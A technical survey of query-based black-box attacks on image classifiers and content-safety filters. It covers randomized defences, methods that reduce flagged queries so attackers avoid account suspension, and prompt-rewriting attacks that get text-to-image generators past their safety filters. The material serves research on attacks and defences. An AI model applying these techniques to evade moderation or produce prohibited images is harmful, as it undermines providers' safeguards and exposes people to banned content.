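PopSkipJump also takes much larger random steps than HopSkipJump. On CIFAR-10, they were 18.5% of the current distance to the original picture, compared with about 0.03% for HopSkipJump. Without noise, the larger steps made little difference to the quality of the results.

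Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested five kinds of randomness on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures:

- changing the label to a random wrong one with a fixed probability
- choosing the label at random according to the classifier's own probabilities
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network
- Gaussian noise added to the picture
- random cropping and resizing

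Other researchers had proposed the last three as defences.

The random labels gave the clearest comparison. This table shows how much further from the original picture each attack finished on the handwritten digits, compared with its result without noise, and the median number of queries it used at the higher noise level.

| Attack | Distance, 5% of labels changed | Distance, 10% changed | Queries at 10% |
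|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05× | 1.08× | 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5× | 6.0× | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of 3 answers | 1.3× | 2.2× | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 34× | 34× | 27,551 |

PopSkipJump needed 14,270 queries without noise, so changing one label in ten increased the number of queries by about a quarter. The increase was almost as large when 5% of labels were changed, possibly because the method had only two candidate values for ε. Taking the majority of three answers cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%, which still leaves many errors over thousands of queries.

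Majority voting handles random labels easily because most answers remain correct for any input. A randomized threshold is harder to average out because it produces the most noise near the decision boundary, where the attacker needs to query. If the filter blocks an input 55% of the time, the majority of three answers is "blocked" only about 57% of the time.

PopSkipJump got about as close to the original pictures against the proposed defences as HopSkipJump did against undefended classifiers after the same number of rounds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that the defences offered almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks. That is true of the distance the attack eventually reaches, but they also report that noise can increase the number of queries by orders of magnitude, and that an attack at high noise levels may need a million. The defences are therefore nearly worthless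 against an attacker with unlimited queries, but the delay from the extra queries could still greatly benefit a provider that bans accounts or charges for queries.

Checks in the PopSkipJump paper suggest that the exact query formula matters less than the larger steps. On a classifier without noise, multiplying HopSkipJump's queries per round by one to five hardly changed its results for the same total number of queries. On noisy classifiers, HopSkipJump with repeated queries at first needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Using PopSkipJump's step size improved it greatly, but PopSkipJump remained much more efficient.

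Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump in 2019 on a defence called region-based classification, which labels many random points around a picture and returns the most common label. The attack succeeded on 82% of handwritten digits with 2,000 queries when no pixel could change by more than 0.3, and on 93% within an ℓ2 distance of 3. The randomness made the binary search unstable, so they stopped it earlier, at a tolerance of 0.01. Because the majority vote removes most of the noise before the defence answers, the test shows little about a filter that draws one random threshold and returns the result.

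### The later case for randomization

Several proposed defenses add noise to the image before it reaches the classifier. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that even a small amount neutralized most of the eight query-based attacks they tried, with little loss of accuracy.

The attacker can respond with larger steps, as PopSkipJump does. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step size, and argued that earlier work had therefore overestimated how well small noise protects a model. When noise and step size were both 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the NES attack almost never failed. But larger steps can also make an attack fail more often. On ImageNet, raising NES's step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its failure rate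 from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Their upper limit on the number of queries the attacker needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the defender's noise and μ is the attacker's step. Compared with no noise, the limit is about 6 times higher when the noise equals the step and about 230 times higher when the noise is 10 times the step. Because this is an upper limit, a cleverer attacker may need far fewer queries.

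Qin and colleagues then tuned the attacks' step sizes and averaged the results of up to ten repeats of each query. The table shows how often two attacks had still not succeeded after 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Both attacks use scores, so a hard-label attacker might do worse.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | NES failures | Square Attack failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
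| Input noise | 93.6% | 5% | 12% |
| Larger noise, classifier trained to tolerate it | 92.4% | 52% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and larger noise | 87.4% | 84% | 73% |

Adding noise to an ordinary classifier reduced its accuracy by three points and gave it little protection. Noise protected a classifier more if it could tolerate larger amounts. Against the Square Attack, adversarial training with noise did 23 points better than adversarial training alone.

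The best results against hard-label attacks come from Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their defence adds noise to the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They reasoned that noise in a hidden layer can often disrupt an attack more than noise in the input, for the same loss of accuracy. The table shows two classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under SignFlip, a hard-label attack that repeatedly shrinks a change to the picture and reverses the sign of random parts of that change.

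| Defence | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, SignFlip | VGG19, no attack | VGG19, SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 20.5% | 96.3% | 6.4% |
| Input noise | 93.5% | 85.5% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| Noise in hidden layers | 92.1% | 82.5% | 93.5% | 76.5% |

The simpler input noise did better here than the new defence. A third method, which distorts the classifier's scores without changing its decision, left accuracy at 20.4% and 5.7%, as expected, since the attacker never sees a score. SignFlip was easier to stop than RayS, the other hard-label attack, which did more damage than the score-based attacks even with the defences in place.

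SignFlip, like HopSkipJump, was designed for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. HopSkipJump also looked weak against randomized answers until Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adapted it. Nguyen and colleagues tested averaging only with attacks that use the classifier's scores. Against VGG19 with noise in its hidden layers, the SignHunter attack reduced accuracy to 43.2% after 1,000 queries. Averaging ten repeats lowered this to 31.7% with the same number of queries, and to 17.0% with 10,000. An adapted hard-label attack might reduce the high figures in the table in the same way, though it would probably need more queries.

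### Honest errors and lucky retries

In these experiments, noise roughly doubled or tripled the classifiers' errors on ordinary pictures. Noise in the hidden layers of the ResNet-50, for example, raised its error rate from 2.3% to 7.9%. A randomized threshold affects only pictures whose scores fall inside the band, so its effect on harmless pictures depends on how many of them score there.

A filter that blocks every picture scoring 0.8 or more always passes a harmless picture scoring 0.75 and blocks a prohibited one scoring 0.85. If it instead draws its threshold uniformly at random between 0.7 and 0.9, it gets each picture wrong 25% of the time. With a range of 0.6 to 0.8, it always blocks the prohibited picture, but it also blocks the harmless one 75% of the time.

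Someone who wants a prohibited picture may be able to get it by repeating a request, without searching for the boundary. If a request passes with probability q = 1 − p(u), it takes 1/q tries on average to succeed, and the chance of at least one success in m tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At q = 25%, success takes four tries on average and has a 94% chance of coming within ten. Even at q = 1%, 69 tries give a 50% chance of success.

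Research on classifiers mostly leaves out attacks that need only one wrong answer to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as successful only if the randomized classifier misclassifies the image in most of its answers. But an image generator delivers the picture the first time the filter lets it through, even if the filter blocks most later attempts.

Even with a fixed threshold, a user can retry a blocked prompt with a new seed and get a different picture that may pass. Randomizing the threshold can make this much easier. Suppose the pictures from a prohibited prompt score 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the threshold fixed at 0.8, about 2.3% of them pass, so the user needs 44 tries on average. If the threshold is instead drawn between 0.7 and 0.9 for each picture, 10% pass and the average falls to ten tries. Drawing it between 0.6 and 0.8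 lets only about 0.2% pass and raises the average to about 470 tries, but it also blocks many more harmless pictures.

A picture that passes because its seed led to a low score may contain less of the prohibited content, but one that passes because the randomly drawn threshold was high contains content the filter would normally block.

### Seeding the randomness from the input

The Philips inventors computed the detector's random number from the picture itself, so attackers could not average out the randomness by submitting the same picture repeatedly. This defence fails for an image generator if the filter computes its threshold from the finished picture, because every new seed gives a different picture and therefore a different threshold, and the user can retry as before.

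The provider could instead compute the threshold from the prompt and a secret key, so that all retries of a prompt get the same threshold but users can't predict it. In the example with an average score of 0.9 and a band from 0.7 to 0.9, this lowers the chance of success within ten tries from 65% to about 38%. A fixed threshold of 0.8 still blocks attacks better, with a 21% chance of success.

Tying the threshold to the prompt also means that a prohibited prompt that happens to get a high threshold keeps it, and anyone who learns the wording can reuse it. An honest user whose harmless prompt gets a low threshold may be refused repeatedly. Both the attacker and the honest user can get a new threshold by changing a word. The provider could compute the threshold from the prompt's meaning so that similar prompts get the same one, but it would then have to decide which prompts count as similar,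 as in stateful detection.

As with the Philips detector, input seeding doesn't stop an attacker who averages over directions, because no two queries are the same. This is a threat mainly where users can upload pictures and change them by small amounts. Someone comparing two prompts has no directions to average over, so the estimate of 800 repeats per prompt is closer to the number they would need, at least while every repeat gets a new seed or threshold.

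## 2023–2026: when blocked queries cost more than allowed ones

An attacker comparing two inputs that a random threshold blocks 50% and 55% of the time may have to submit each one 800 times. About 840 of those 1,600 queries are blocked. If the provider only charges per query, a blocked query costs the attacker no more than an allowed one. If it suspends an account after seven violations, the blocked queries use up about 120 accounts.

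Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should stop judging attacks by their total number of queries alone. They proposed

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries and Q_flagged counts the flagged ones. Every query costs c₀, which covers things like fees and progress towards a rate limit. A flagged query costs c_flagged on top, because it can lead to throttling, a suspension or a ban. Suppose c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 1,000. An attack with 300 queries, 200 of them flagged, costs 200,300. An attack with 5,000 queries and only 50 flags costs 55,000, although it sends almost 17 times as many pictures.

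By this measure, a photograph of a puppy counts as flagged if the filter wrongly blocks it, and a successful adversarial input never does.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of research on such attacks, compares them to guessing a password. A login service limits the number of wrong passwords, then locks the account for a while and raises an alert. The paper objects that attacks on classifiers usually assume the provider allows unlimited guesses.

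### Why at least half the queries get flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries in the tests on 500 ImageNet pictures described earlier. ImageNet has little or no prohibited content, so they treated each picture's original class as prohibited and flagged a query if the classifier still assigned it to that class. The table separates checks from distance measurements.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Share of all queries | Share of checks | Share of distance measurements |
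|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 84% | 84% | none used |
| OPT | 4,975 | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 53% | 52% | 57% |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | 953 | 54% | 55% | 43% |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 1,789 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| RayS | 244 | 74% | 67% | 78% |

Most of these shares are close to half because HopSkipJump takes small random steps from a point on the boundary, and if the boundary is nearly flat there, half of the steps end on the blocked side. Each midpoint in a binary search is also equally likely to be on either side. Each answer carries about one bit, so an attacker learns about two bits per flagged query.

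The Boundary Attack and RayS do worse because they test whether a new direction beats the best one so far. Most new directions don't, and each failure is a blocked query. RayS's distance measurements probably also produce many blocked queries. The binary search runs between the original picture and one that already passes, but an accepted flip often shortens the distance only slightly, so the boundary is close to the passing picture. If it lies 95% of the way there from the original, the tests at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% are all blocked.

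### Eggs and floors

To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed from a well-known puzzle. An egg breaks if dropped from above a certain floor of a building, and the task is to find that floor without breaking too many eggs. With only one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

An attacker measuring the distance to a decision boundary can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries overall. Suppose a line from an allowed picture to a blocked one is divided into 1,000 steps. A binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, about five of them flagged. A line search starts at the allowed end and moves one step at a time until the filter blocks a picture, so it causes only one flag but can take up to about 1,000 queries.

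A two-stage search is a compromise between making few queries and causing few flags. Over a range of 1,000 steps, it first jumps about 32 steps at a time (the square root of 1,000) until it causes a flag, then returns to the last allowed point and moves one step at a time until it causes another. This takes at most about 63 queries and two flags.

The exact solution to the puzzle is slightly better. With two flags, the attacker can make the first jump 45 steps long, the next 44, then 43 and so on, so that a later first flag leaves fewer steps to search in the second stage. The table shows the fewest queries that guarantee success on a line of 1,000 steps.

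| Maximum number of flags | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 |

Accepting a second flag saves more than 950 queries. A third saves 26, and after that there is little left to gain.

RayS can sometimes avoid even the one flag. After a successful flip, the search has to show that the new direction is better, but not exactly how much better. Debenedetti and colleagues' version moves inwards from the current distance and stops once it reaches 90% of that distance without a flag.

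### Where a line search doesn't help

An attacker can't avoid flags by making a check slower, because each check is a single query that is either blocked or allowed. To get fewer flags from random checks, the attacker would have to know in advance which directions lead to the blocked side, which is what the checks are meant to find out. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore saw no easy way to improve the Boundary Attack, which consists entirely of checks. Checks also make up 93% of the queries in the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump.

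For HopSkipJump, they brought back OPT's distance measurements, which are wasteful if blocked and allowed queries count equally. But measuring a distance to one part in a thousand with a line search gives about ten bits of information for one flag, compared with two bits per flag for checks. Their hybrid replaces every 20 checks with one distance measurement and keeps HopSkipJump's other steps.

Counting bits overstates the benefit of this exchange, because the attacker wants an accurate direction and much of the detail in a precise distance doesn't help. The cosine formulas given earlier for a flat boundary imply that 100 checks estimate the gradient as well as about 64 exact distance measurements. The checks cause about 50 flags, while the measurements cause at least 64. The hybrid still caused fewer flags than HopSkipJump in the experiments, possibly because it takes many rough steps instead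 of a few careful ones.

Debenedetti and colleagues also adapted two theorems to compare the methods. OPT's estimator with line searches causes on the order of T²/d flags over T rounds in d dimensions, while Sign-OPT's causes on the order of T²d for a similar guarantee of progress. Sign-OPT's count is larger by a factor of d², which is more than 20 billion for a picture with 150,528 values. But the OPT result assumes T/d measurements per round, which is less than one for such a picture until the attack has run for 150,528 rounds, so it has little bearing on attacks that stop after 1,000 flags, as all of theirs did.

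### Fewer flags, many more queries

The next table shows how the new searches performed on the ResNet-50 at the same target distances as before (8/255 for RayS and an ℓ2 distance of 10 for the others). The counts for the new versions are approximate because they are calculated from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report. For OPT and HopSkipJump, the researchers ran only the two-stage searches and calculated how many queries a full line search would have needed.

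| Attack | Search | Flagged queries | Allowed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Binary (original) | 244 | 84 |
| RayS | Line, stopping early | 103 | 287 |
| RayS | Two-stage, stopping early | 138 | 77 |
| OPT | Binary (original) | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT | Line | 686 | 1.67 million |
| OPT | Two-stage | 1,216 | 22,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump hybrid | Line | 611 | 1.13 million |
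| HopSkipJump hybrid | Two-stage | 1,222 | 24,000 |

Across all their tests, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, which had started with the most flags. With a line search, OPT even caused fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump. The ℓ2 attacks needed far more queries to achieve these reductions, though. The hybrid needed about 1,400 times as many allowed queries as HopSkipJump, and about 650 times as many queries in total.

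RayS with a two-stage search needed fewer flagged queries and fewer allowed ones than the original RayS, so its total cost is lower whatever a flagged query costs. The full line search lowers the total further if a flagged query costs more than about six times as much as an allowed one. The HopSkipJump hybrid has a lower total cost than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an allowed one.

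Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from the limits on two social networks. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photos to an album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, but both restricted or suspended accounts after perhaps five to ten violations. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 allowed ones. The hybrid's break-even point is inside that range, so it might be worth using on some services but not others.

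They also repeated the tests on two binary classifiers. One separated dogs from everything else, and the other was a detector of sexual images that researchers had used to filter LAION, a large collection of pictures for training image models. RayS with a line search needed between 103 and 181 flags on the three classifiers, fewer than half as many as the original RayS.

Their count of flags leaves out stateful detection, as they acknowledge. A line search sends hundreds of pictures, each a tiny step from the last along one line, so a detector that compares each query with earlier ones would find more similar queries than in a binary search. An attacker who faces both a limit on flags and a similarity detector can't simply trade flagged queries for unflagged ones.

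### Twelve accounts or twenty-five

On the commercial detector of sexual images, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the original RayS with the line-search version on the same 200 ImageNet pictures. The detector rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or a 5 as a flag. These are the median numbers of queries for a median change of 32/255 (the paper prints "32/355" in places, apparently by mistake):

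| | Flagged | Allowed | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 172 | 53 | 225 | 76% |
| RayS with line search | 79 | 232 | 311 | 25% |

The line search reduced flags by a factor of 2.2 but used 38% more queries. (The paper gives the increase as 21%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The line search saves the attacker money if a flagged query costs more than about twice as much as an allowed one. But the changes to the pictures are still visible at this distance.

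The detector was a paid service meant to receive explicit pictures, so it charged the same for every query and banned nobody. To estimate how many accounts the attack would need elsewhere, Debenedetti and colleagues applied Facebook's rules to these counts. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first violation, or strike, brings a warning, and two to six strikes bring temporary limits on particular features. At seven, the user can't post anything for a day. An attacker who switches accounts at that point would need 25 accounts for 172 flags and 12 for 79.

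Those are the accounts needed for one picture of median difficulty, and the estimate assumes a fairly lenient rule. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, allows the company to remove an account after five strikes, or after one if the violation is severe enough. The attacks would need 35 and 16 accounts if Meta removed each account at five strikes, or 172 and 79 if it did so at the first. Meta also tries to disable accounts that people create to get around its restrictions, so a provider that connects several accounts to one person can end the attack much sooner than these estimates suggest.

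The line search has the same relative advantage under each rule, but an attack that needs 79 accounts for one visibly altered picture may not be worth the effort. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that the whole approach has a similar problem, because a few hundred flagged queries are still enough to alert a defender. The alert can lead to stricter limits, a human review or a new detection rule, and the provider may have closed a gap by the time the attacker finds it.

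Laboratory counts may also overstate how well the attacks work. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than research papers had claimed. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

### Splitting the line by cost

A line search makes sense if allowed queries are free, and a binary search if they cost as much as flagged ones. Most services are somewhere in between. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) proposed a method for any ratio between the two costs. It sets the cost of an allowed query at 1 and calls the cost of a flagged one c*, which equals 1 + c_flagged/c₀ in the earlier formula.

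Their search divides the remaining interval in the proportion 1 to c*, with the short part at the allowed end. If c* is 9, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the allowed end to the blocked end. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the filter blocks the test picture 10% of the time. The average cost per test is then the same for flagged queries (10% of 9) as for allowed ones (90% of 1), at 0.9 each. A flag shrinks the interval to a tenth of its length, while an allowed query removes only a tenth of it.

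When c* is 1, this is an ordinary binary search, and it becomes a line search as c* grows. The table shows the average cost of finding the boundary on a line of 1,000 steps.

| Cost of a flagged query, c* | Binary | Line | Two-stage | Split by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 33 | 10 |
| 10 | 55 | 510 | 50 | about 40 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,970 | 1,500 |

In general, Salmani and colleagues proved that the expected cost is

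O(c* log_(c*+1)(1/τ)),

where τ is the precision, so 1/τ is the number of steps. The notation O(…) means that the cost grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. A binary search costs on the order of c* log(1/τ), so the new search is cheaper by a factor that grows with log(c* + 1).

Each test has a probability of 1/(c* + 1) of costing c* and shortening the interval by a factor of c* + 1. Otherwise, it costs 1 and hardly changes the interval. Salmani and colleagues worked upwards from short intervals to show that the expected cost stays below 2c* times log_(c*+1)(1/τ), rounded up. For 1,000 steps and a c* of 1,000, the limit is 2,000, compared with an actual average of about 1,500. They say their split minimizes the expected cost, but an upper limit doesn't prove that.

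The practical gain was close to what the theory suggests. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures with c* = 1,000, binary searches cost about 2.5 times as much as the new searches.

### Checks from a safer starting point

Salmani and colleagues also found a way to get fewer flags from single checks, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought difficult. Their method moves HopSkipJump's starting point slightly off the boundary into the allowed region, away from the original picture, before taking the random steps. Most of these steps then stay on the allowed side, and the distance moved determines how many do.

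The attacker then has to weight the answers differently. If the filter allows 90% of the steps, an allowed step counts for 0.1 in its own direction, and a flagged step counts for 0.9 in the opposite direction. This balances the two kinds of answer, as HopSkipJump does when it subtracts the average from an uneven set. Flags are rarer, and each one gives the attacker more information about where the boundary is.

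Each query is less informative on average, so the attacker needs more of them. For a flat boundary in many dimensions, these numbers of queries all give the same accuracy:

| Share of steps allowed | Queries | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 186 | 19 | 167 |
| 99% | 887 | 9 | 878 |

Moving from 50% to 90% removes almost two thirds of the flags for fewer than twice as many queries. Moving to 99% halves the remaining flags but takes nearly five times as many queries as 90%. The best choice depends on c*, and Salmani and colleagues compute that choice numerically. By the same reasoning, the distance measurements in the HopSkipJump hybrid would cause at least 64 flags for this accuracy and take far more allowed queries.

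They added both changes to HopSkipJump and two related attacks, and compared the results at equal total cost. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance for HopSkipJump on one ImageNet classifier.

| Cost of a flagged query, c* | Total cost allowed | HopSkipJump | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

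The changes hardly matter when flags carry a small penalty, but at a ratio of 1,000 they halve the distance. Most of that reduction comes from the shifted checks, which makes sense because the attack spends more than 90% of its queries on checks. The shifted checks alone reduce the distance to 14.62, while the new search alone reduces it to 19.07.

Salmani and colleagues summarize the improvement as up to 40%, although a few results, including the last two in the table, are better than that. In the conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), they specify that the 40% is a reduction in the size of the change to the picture, not in the attacker's costs. The improvement is of limited use if the original change was already too small to see.

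Their attacks beat Debenedetti and colleagues' hybrid at cost ratios of 10,000 and 100,000. They beat it even when only flagged queries were counted, which is the comparison the hybrid was designed for.

However, the method requires the attacker to choose a value for c*, and the true value depends on enforcement rules that most providers keep private. Penalties also rarely grow in proportion to the number of flags. Under Meta's rules, the first strike brings a warning and the seventh brings a one-day ban on posting, so no single c* describes both. Salmani and colleagues note that the method has an extra setting that may need tuning for each situation, and that it assumes the boundary is nearly flat close to the starting point. They also expect difficulties with text prompts, because words are discrete.

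### A million harmless pictures

Salmani and colleagues mainly object to the earlier line searches because allowed queries also use up accounts. They estimate that the HopSkipJump hybrid sends about a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a service suspends accounts after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. But if the service limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, a million allowed queries use up about 400 accounts.

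Debenedetti and colleagues' results imply about 1,900 allowed queries per flag instead of 10,000. At that rate, 100 flags still require about 77 accounts, so the objection holds. But an account that reaches its daily limit can post again the next day, so the 400 accounts are better understood as 400 days of use, which could mean 400 accounts for a day or one account for more than a year.

A provider can use this by limiting both flags and total queries. Suppose it suspends accounts after seven flags and limits each one to 2,400 queries a day. The original HopSkipJump needs 137 accounts for its 953 flags, though its 1,752 total queries would fit within one account's daily limit. The hybrid needs 88 accounts for its 611 flags, but its 1.13 million allowed queries take 473 account-days. With all 88 accounts working at once, the attack still lasts more than five days.

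The same daily limit does not slow RayS with a line search, which needs fewer than 400 queries in total and causes 103 flags. To slow this attack, the provider has to act on the flags.

### Counting flags before success

Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that researchers could also use their measure to judge defences, by counting how many flags an attack causes before it succeeds. A provider can compare that number with its own threshold for suspending accounts. If the best known attack causes 100 flags and the provider suspends accounts after seven, an attacker needs about 15 accounts. A defence that doubles the number of flags also doubles the number of accounts needed, even if every attack still succeeds eventually.

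The number of flags means little without the size of the image changes. The attacker fooled the commercial detector after only 79 flags, compared with 103 for the ResNet-50, but had to change the pictures four times as much.

An experiment in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* suggests that counting flagged queries can rank a defence differently from the usual measures. Adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under the score-based Square Attack from 43% to 81%. But in a separate simulation that continued until every attack succeeded, it raised the average number of queries only from 63 to 72, and the margins of error overlapped. Nearly all of those queries would count as flagged, because the attack starts from the original picture and stops when the classifier gets it wrong.

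Providers also have to decide whether to act on the number of flags or on their share of all queries. Using the share is fairer to people who upload a lot. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 of them can expect ten flags and has about an 87% chance of reaching seven. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance is less than one in 10,000. But a rule based on the share would miss the HopSkipJump hybrid, because only about 0.05% of its queries are flagged, half the rate for an honest user under the filter with 0.1% false positives.

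The measure doesn't cover every attack, because a picture prepared on a substitute model may pass the first time without causing a flag. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the substitute on the target's own answers does cause flags. The attacker needs examples of what the target blocks, and collecting each one causes a flag.

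## 2023–2026: image generators as the target

The flag counts above come from classifiers that accept pictures directly. An attacker targeting an image generator's output checker has to work through the generator, because the attacker chooses u and the checker classifies G(u, z). Adding invisible noise to a finished picture achieves nothing, since the attacker only receives pictures that have already passed the checker.

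### Steering a picture with words

If a service fixed the seed and let users submit any list of numbers in place of a prompt, the score s(G(u, z)) would usually change smoothly with u. HopSkipJump could then estimate the score's gradient as it does for a classifier, treating the generator as part of the function under attack.

This method fails on prompts because they can't be changed by tiny amounts. HopSkipJump can combine the results of 100 small random steps because, close to one point, the effect of a step is nearly the sum of the effects of its parts. The effects of changing words don't add up this way, since two harmless words can describe something prohibited when they appear side by side. If each word of a ten-word prompt has 20 plausible substitutes, the prompt has 200 neighbours that differ by one word and about 17 trillion versions in all. Testing the neighbours doesn't show what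 happens when two words change together.

The attacker can't see the blocked picture and so can't measure how far a new picture is from it. Researchers therefore usually use another model to check whether the new picture shows what the original prompt described.

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) argued in *SneakyPrompt* that any safety filter, even one that inspects images, can be treated as a boundary in the space of text embeddings. Random seeds blur that boundary. The idea also fits keyword filters poorly, because two prompts can have almost the same embedding when only one contains a listed word, which leaves no smooth boundary to follow.

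Wen and colleagues took 50 pairs of successful prompts from each of three collections, computed the midpoint between each pair's embeddings, and looked up the nearest real prompt. Only 15.6% to 23.5% of the prompts found this way passed the filters and kept the intended content. (One test per pair would give multiples of 2%, so the figures presumably average several runs.) They concluded that the region of successful prompts isn't convex, meaning that a line between two of its points can leave it. But some tests may have failed because the nearest real prompt wasn't very close to the midpoint.

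A boundary-following attack doesn't need the blocked region to be convex, and a classifier's regions aren't convex either. If one end of a line is blocked and the other is allowed, a binary search with reliable answers always finds a point where the decision changes, even if the line has several such points.

The next table compares prompts with pictures that a user uploads for editing.

| What boundary-following attacks use | Prompt | Uploaded picture |
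|---|---|---|
| Very small steps | No | Down to one colour level |
| A midpoint between two inputs | Rarely | Yes |
| Similar scores for similar inputs | Not reliably | Only if the generator preserves small changes |
| The same answer every time | Only from a fixed text filter | Only from a fixed filter on the upload |
| An allowed input to start from | Yes | Yes |

### Where two filters meet

With several filters, the allowed region is the intersection of the filters' separate allowed regions, and the attacker sees only the combined decision.

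Wen and colleagues use gradients to show how escaping one filter can bring a request closer to rejection by another. Let f₁ and f₂ be two filters' scores in a continuous space. A small step of size ε along −∇f₁, the direction in which the first score falls fastest, changes the second score by about

−ε ∇f₁ · ∇f₂.

This is an increase whenever the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore needs to know which filter caused a refusal.

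In a continuous space, though, the attacker can still estimate a useful direction from the combined decision. At a corner where two flat boundaries meet, a small random step passes only if both filters allow it. HopSkipJump's average then points midway between the two escape directions, which leads away from both filters. The signal is weaker than at a single boundary, so the attacker needs more queries for the same accuracy. If the escape directions are 120 degrees apart, a sixth of the random steps pass, and the attacker needs about 2.2 times as many queries. At 150 degrees, one step in 12 passes and the factor is about 4.6.

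An attacker who writes prompts can't compute such an average and has to find wording that passes every filter at once. To measure how rare such wording is, Wen and colleagues had a language model produce 10,000 random rewordings of prohibited prompts, then counted those that passed and still produced an image with the intended content.

| Filters | Successful rewordings | Average tries for one success |
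|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.3% | 8 |
| Text and image | 2.7% | 37 |
| Text, image and a comparison of the two | 0.4% | 250 |

They say the success rate shrinks multiplicatively, as it would if the filters decided independently. Their table can't confirm this because it doesn't show how often each filter alone passes prompts. The averages also don't show differences between prompts, such as whether half of all rewordings might work for one prohibited picture and none for another.

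### What the attackers could see

Four studies attack generators by rewriting prompts, each with a different method:

- SneakyPrompt uses trial and error to learn which replacements work.
- Peng, Ke and Liu (2024), in *UPAM*, train a language model to do the rewriting.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, improve a group of candidate prompts over many rounds. They call their method TCBS.
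- Wen and colleagues' method, CRACK, has three language-model agents propose and judge rewordings.

Much of the testing used Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and run with filters of their choice.

| Attack | Feedback from the target | Other help | Main targets | Queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Decision, returned picture | Local text encoder | Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 | Up to 60 search steps |
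| UPAM | Decision, then returned picture | Language model | Released models similar to DALL·E, DALL·E 2 and Imagen | Not reported |
| TCBS | Text filter's decision, image checker's score, picture | Unfiltered local generator | Stable Diffusion | 532 on average |
| CRACK | Decision, returned picture | Local filters, language models | Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 | 6, counted differently |

None of the complete methods relies solely on the one bit that shows whether an output was blocked. When a request passes, SneakyPrompt uses CLIP, a model that converts text and pictures into comparable embeddings, to measure how well the returned picture matches the original prompt. It gives a blocked request only a penalty, whose size depends on how long the search has been running.

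Yang and colleagues also describe a cheaper version that compares the prompts themselves on the attacker's own computer and queries the service only to learn whether a candidate passes. The service's feedback is hard-label, but the attack still needs a local text encoder. For Stable Diffusion, this can be an exact copy of the target's encoder, which is public. They report that this version produces worse pictures and that its prompts pass less often.

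UPAM's first stage comes closest to a boundary-following attack. Peng and colleagues search over the settings of the language model that writes the prompts, because those settings are numbers that can be changed by small amounts. They try ten nearby settings at a time and move away from the ones that lead to refusals, so the search can make progress before the target has returned any pictures. A second stage uses returned pictures to recover the intended content.

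Ten directions are very few for such a search. If the language model had a million adjustable parameters, the formula for a flat boundary would give a cosine of only about 0.0025. The stage works anyway, perhaps because many rewordings get past the filters and the search doesn't need the best one.

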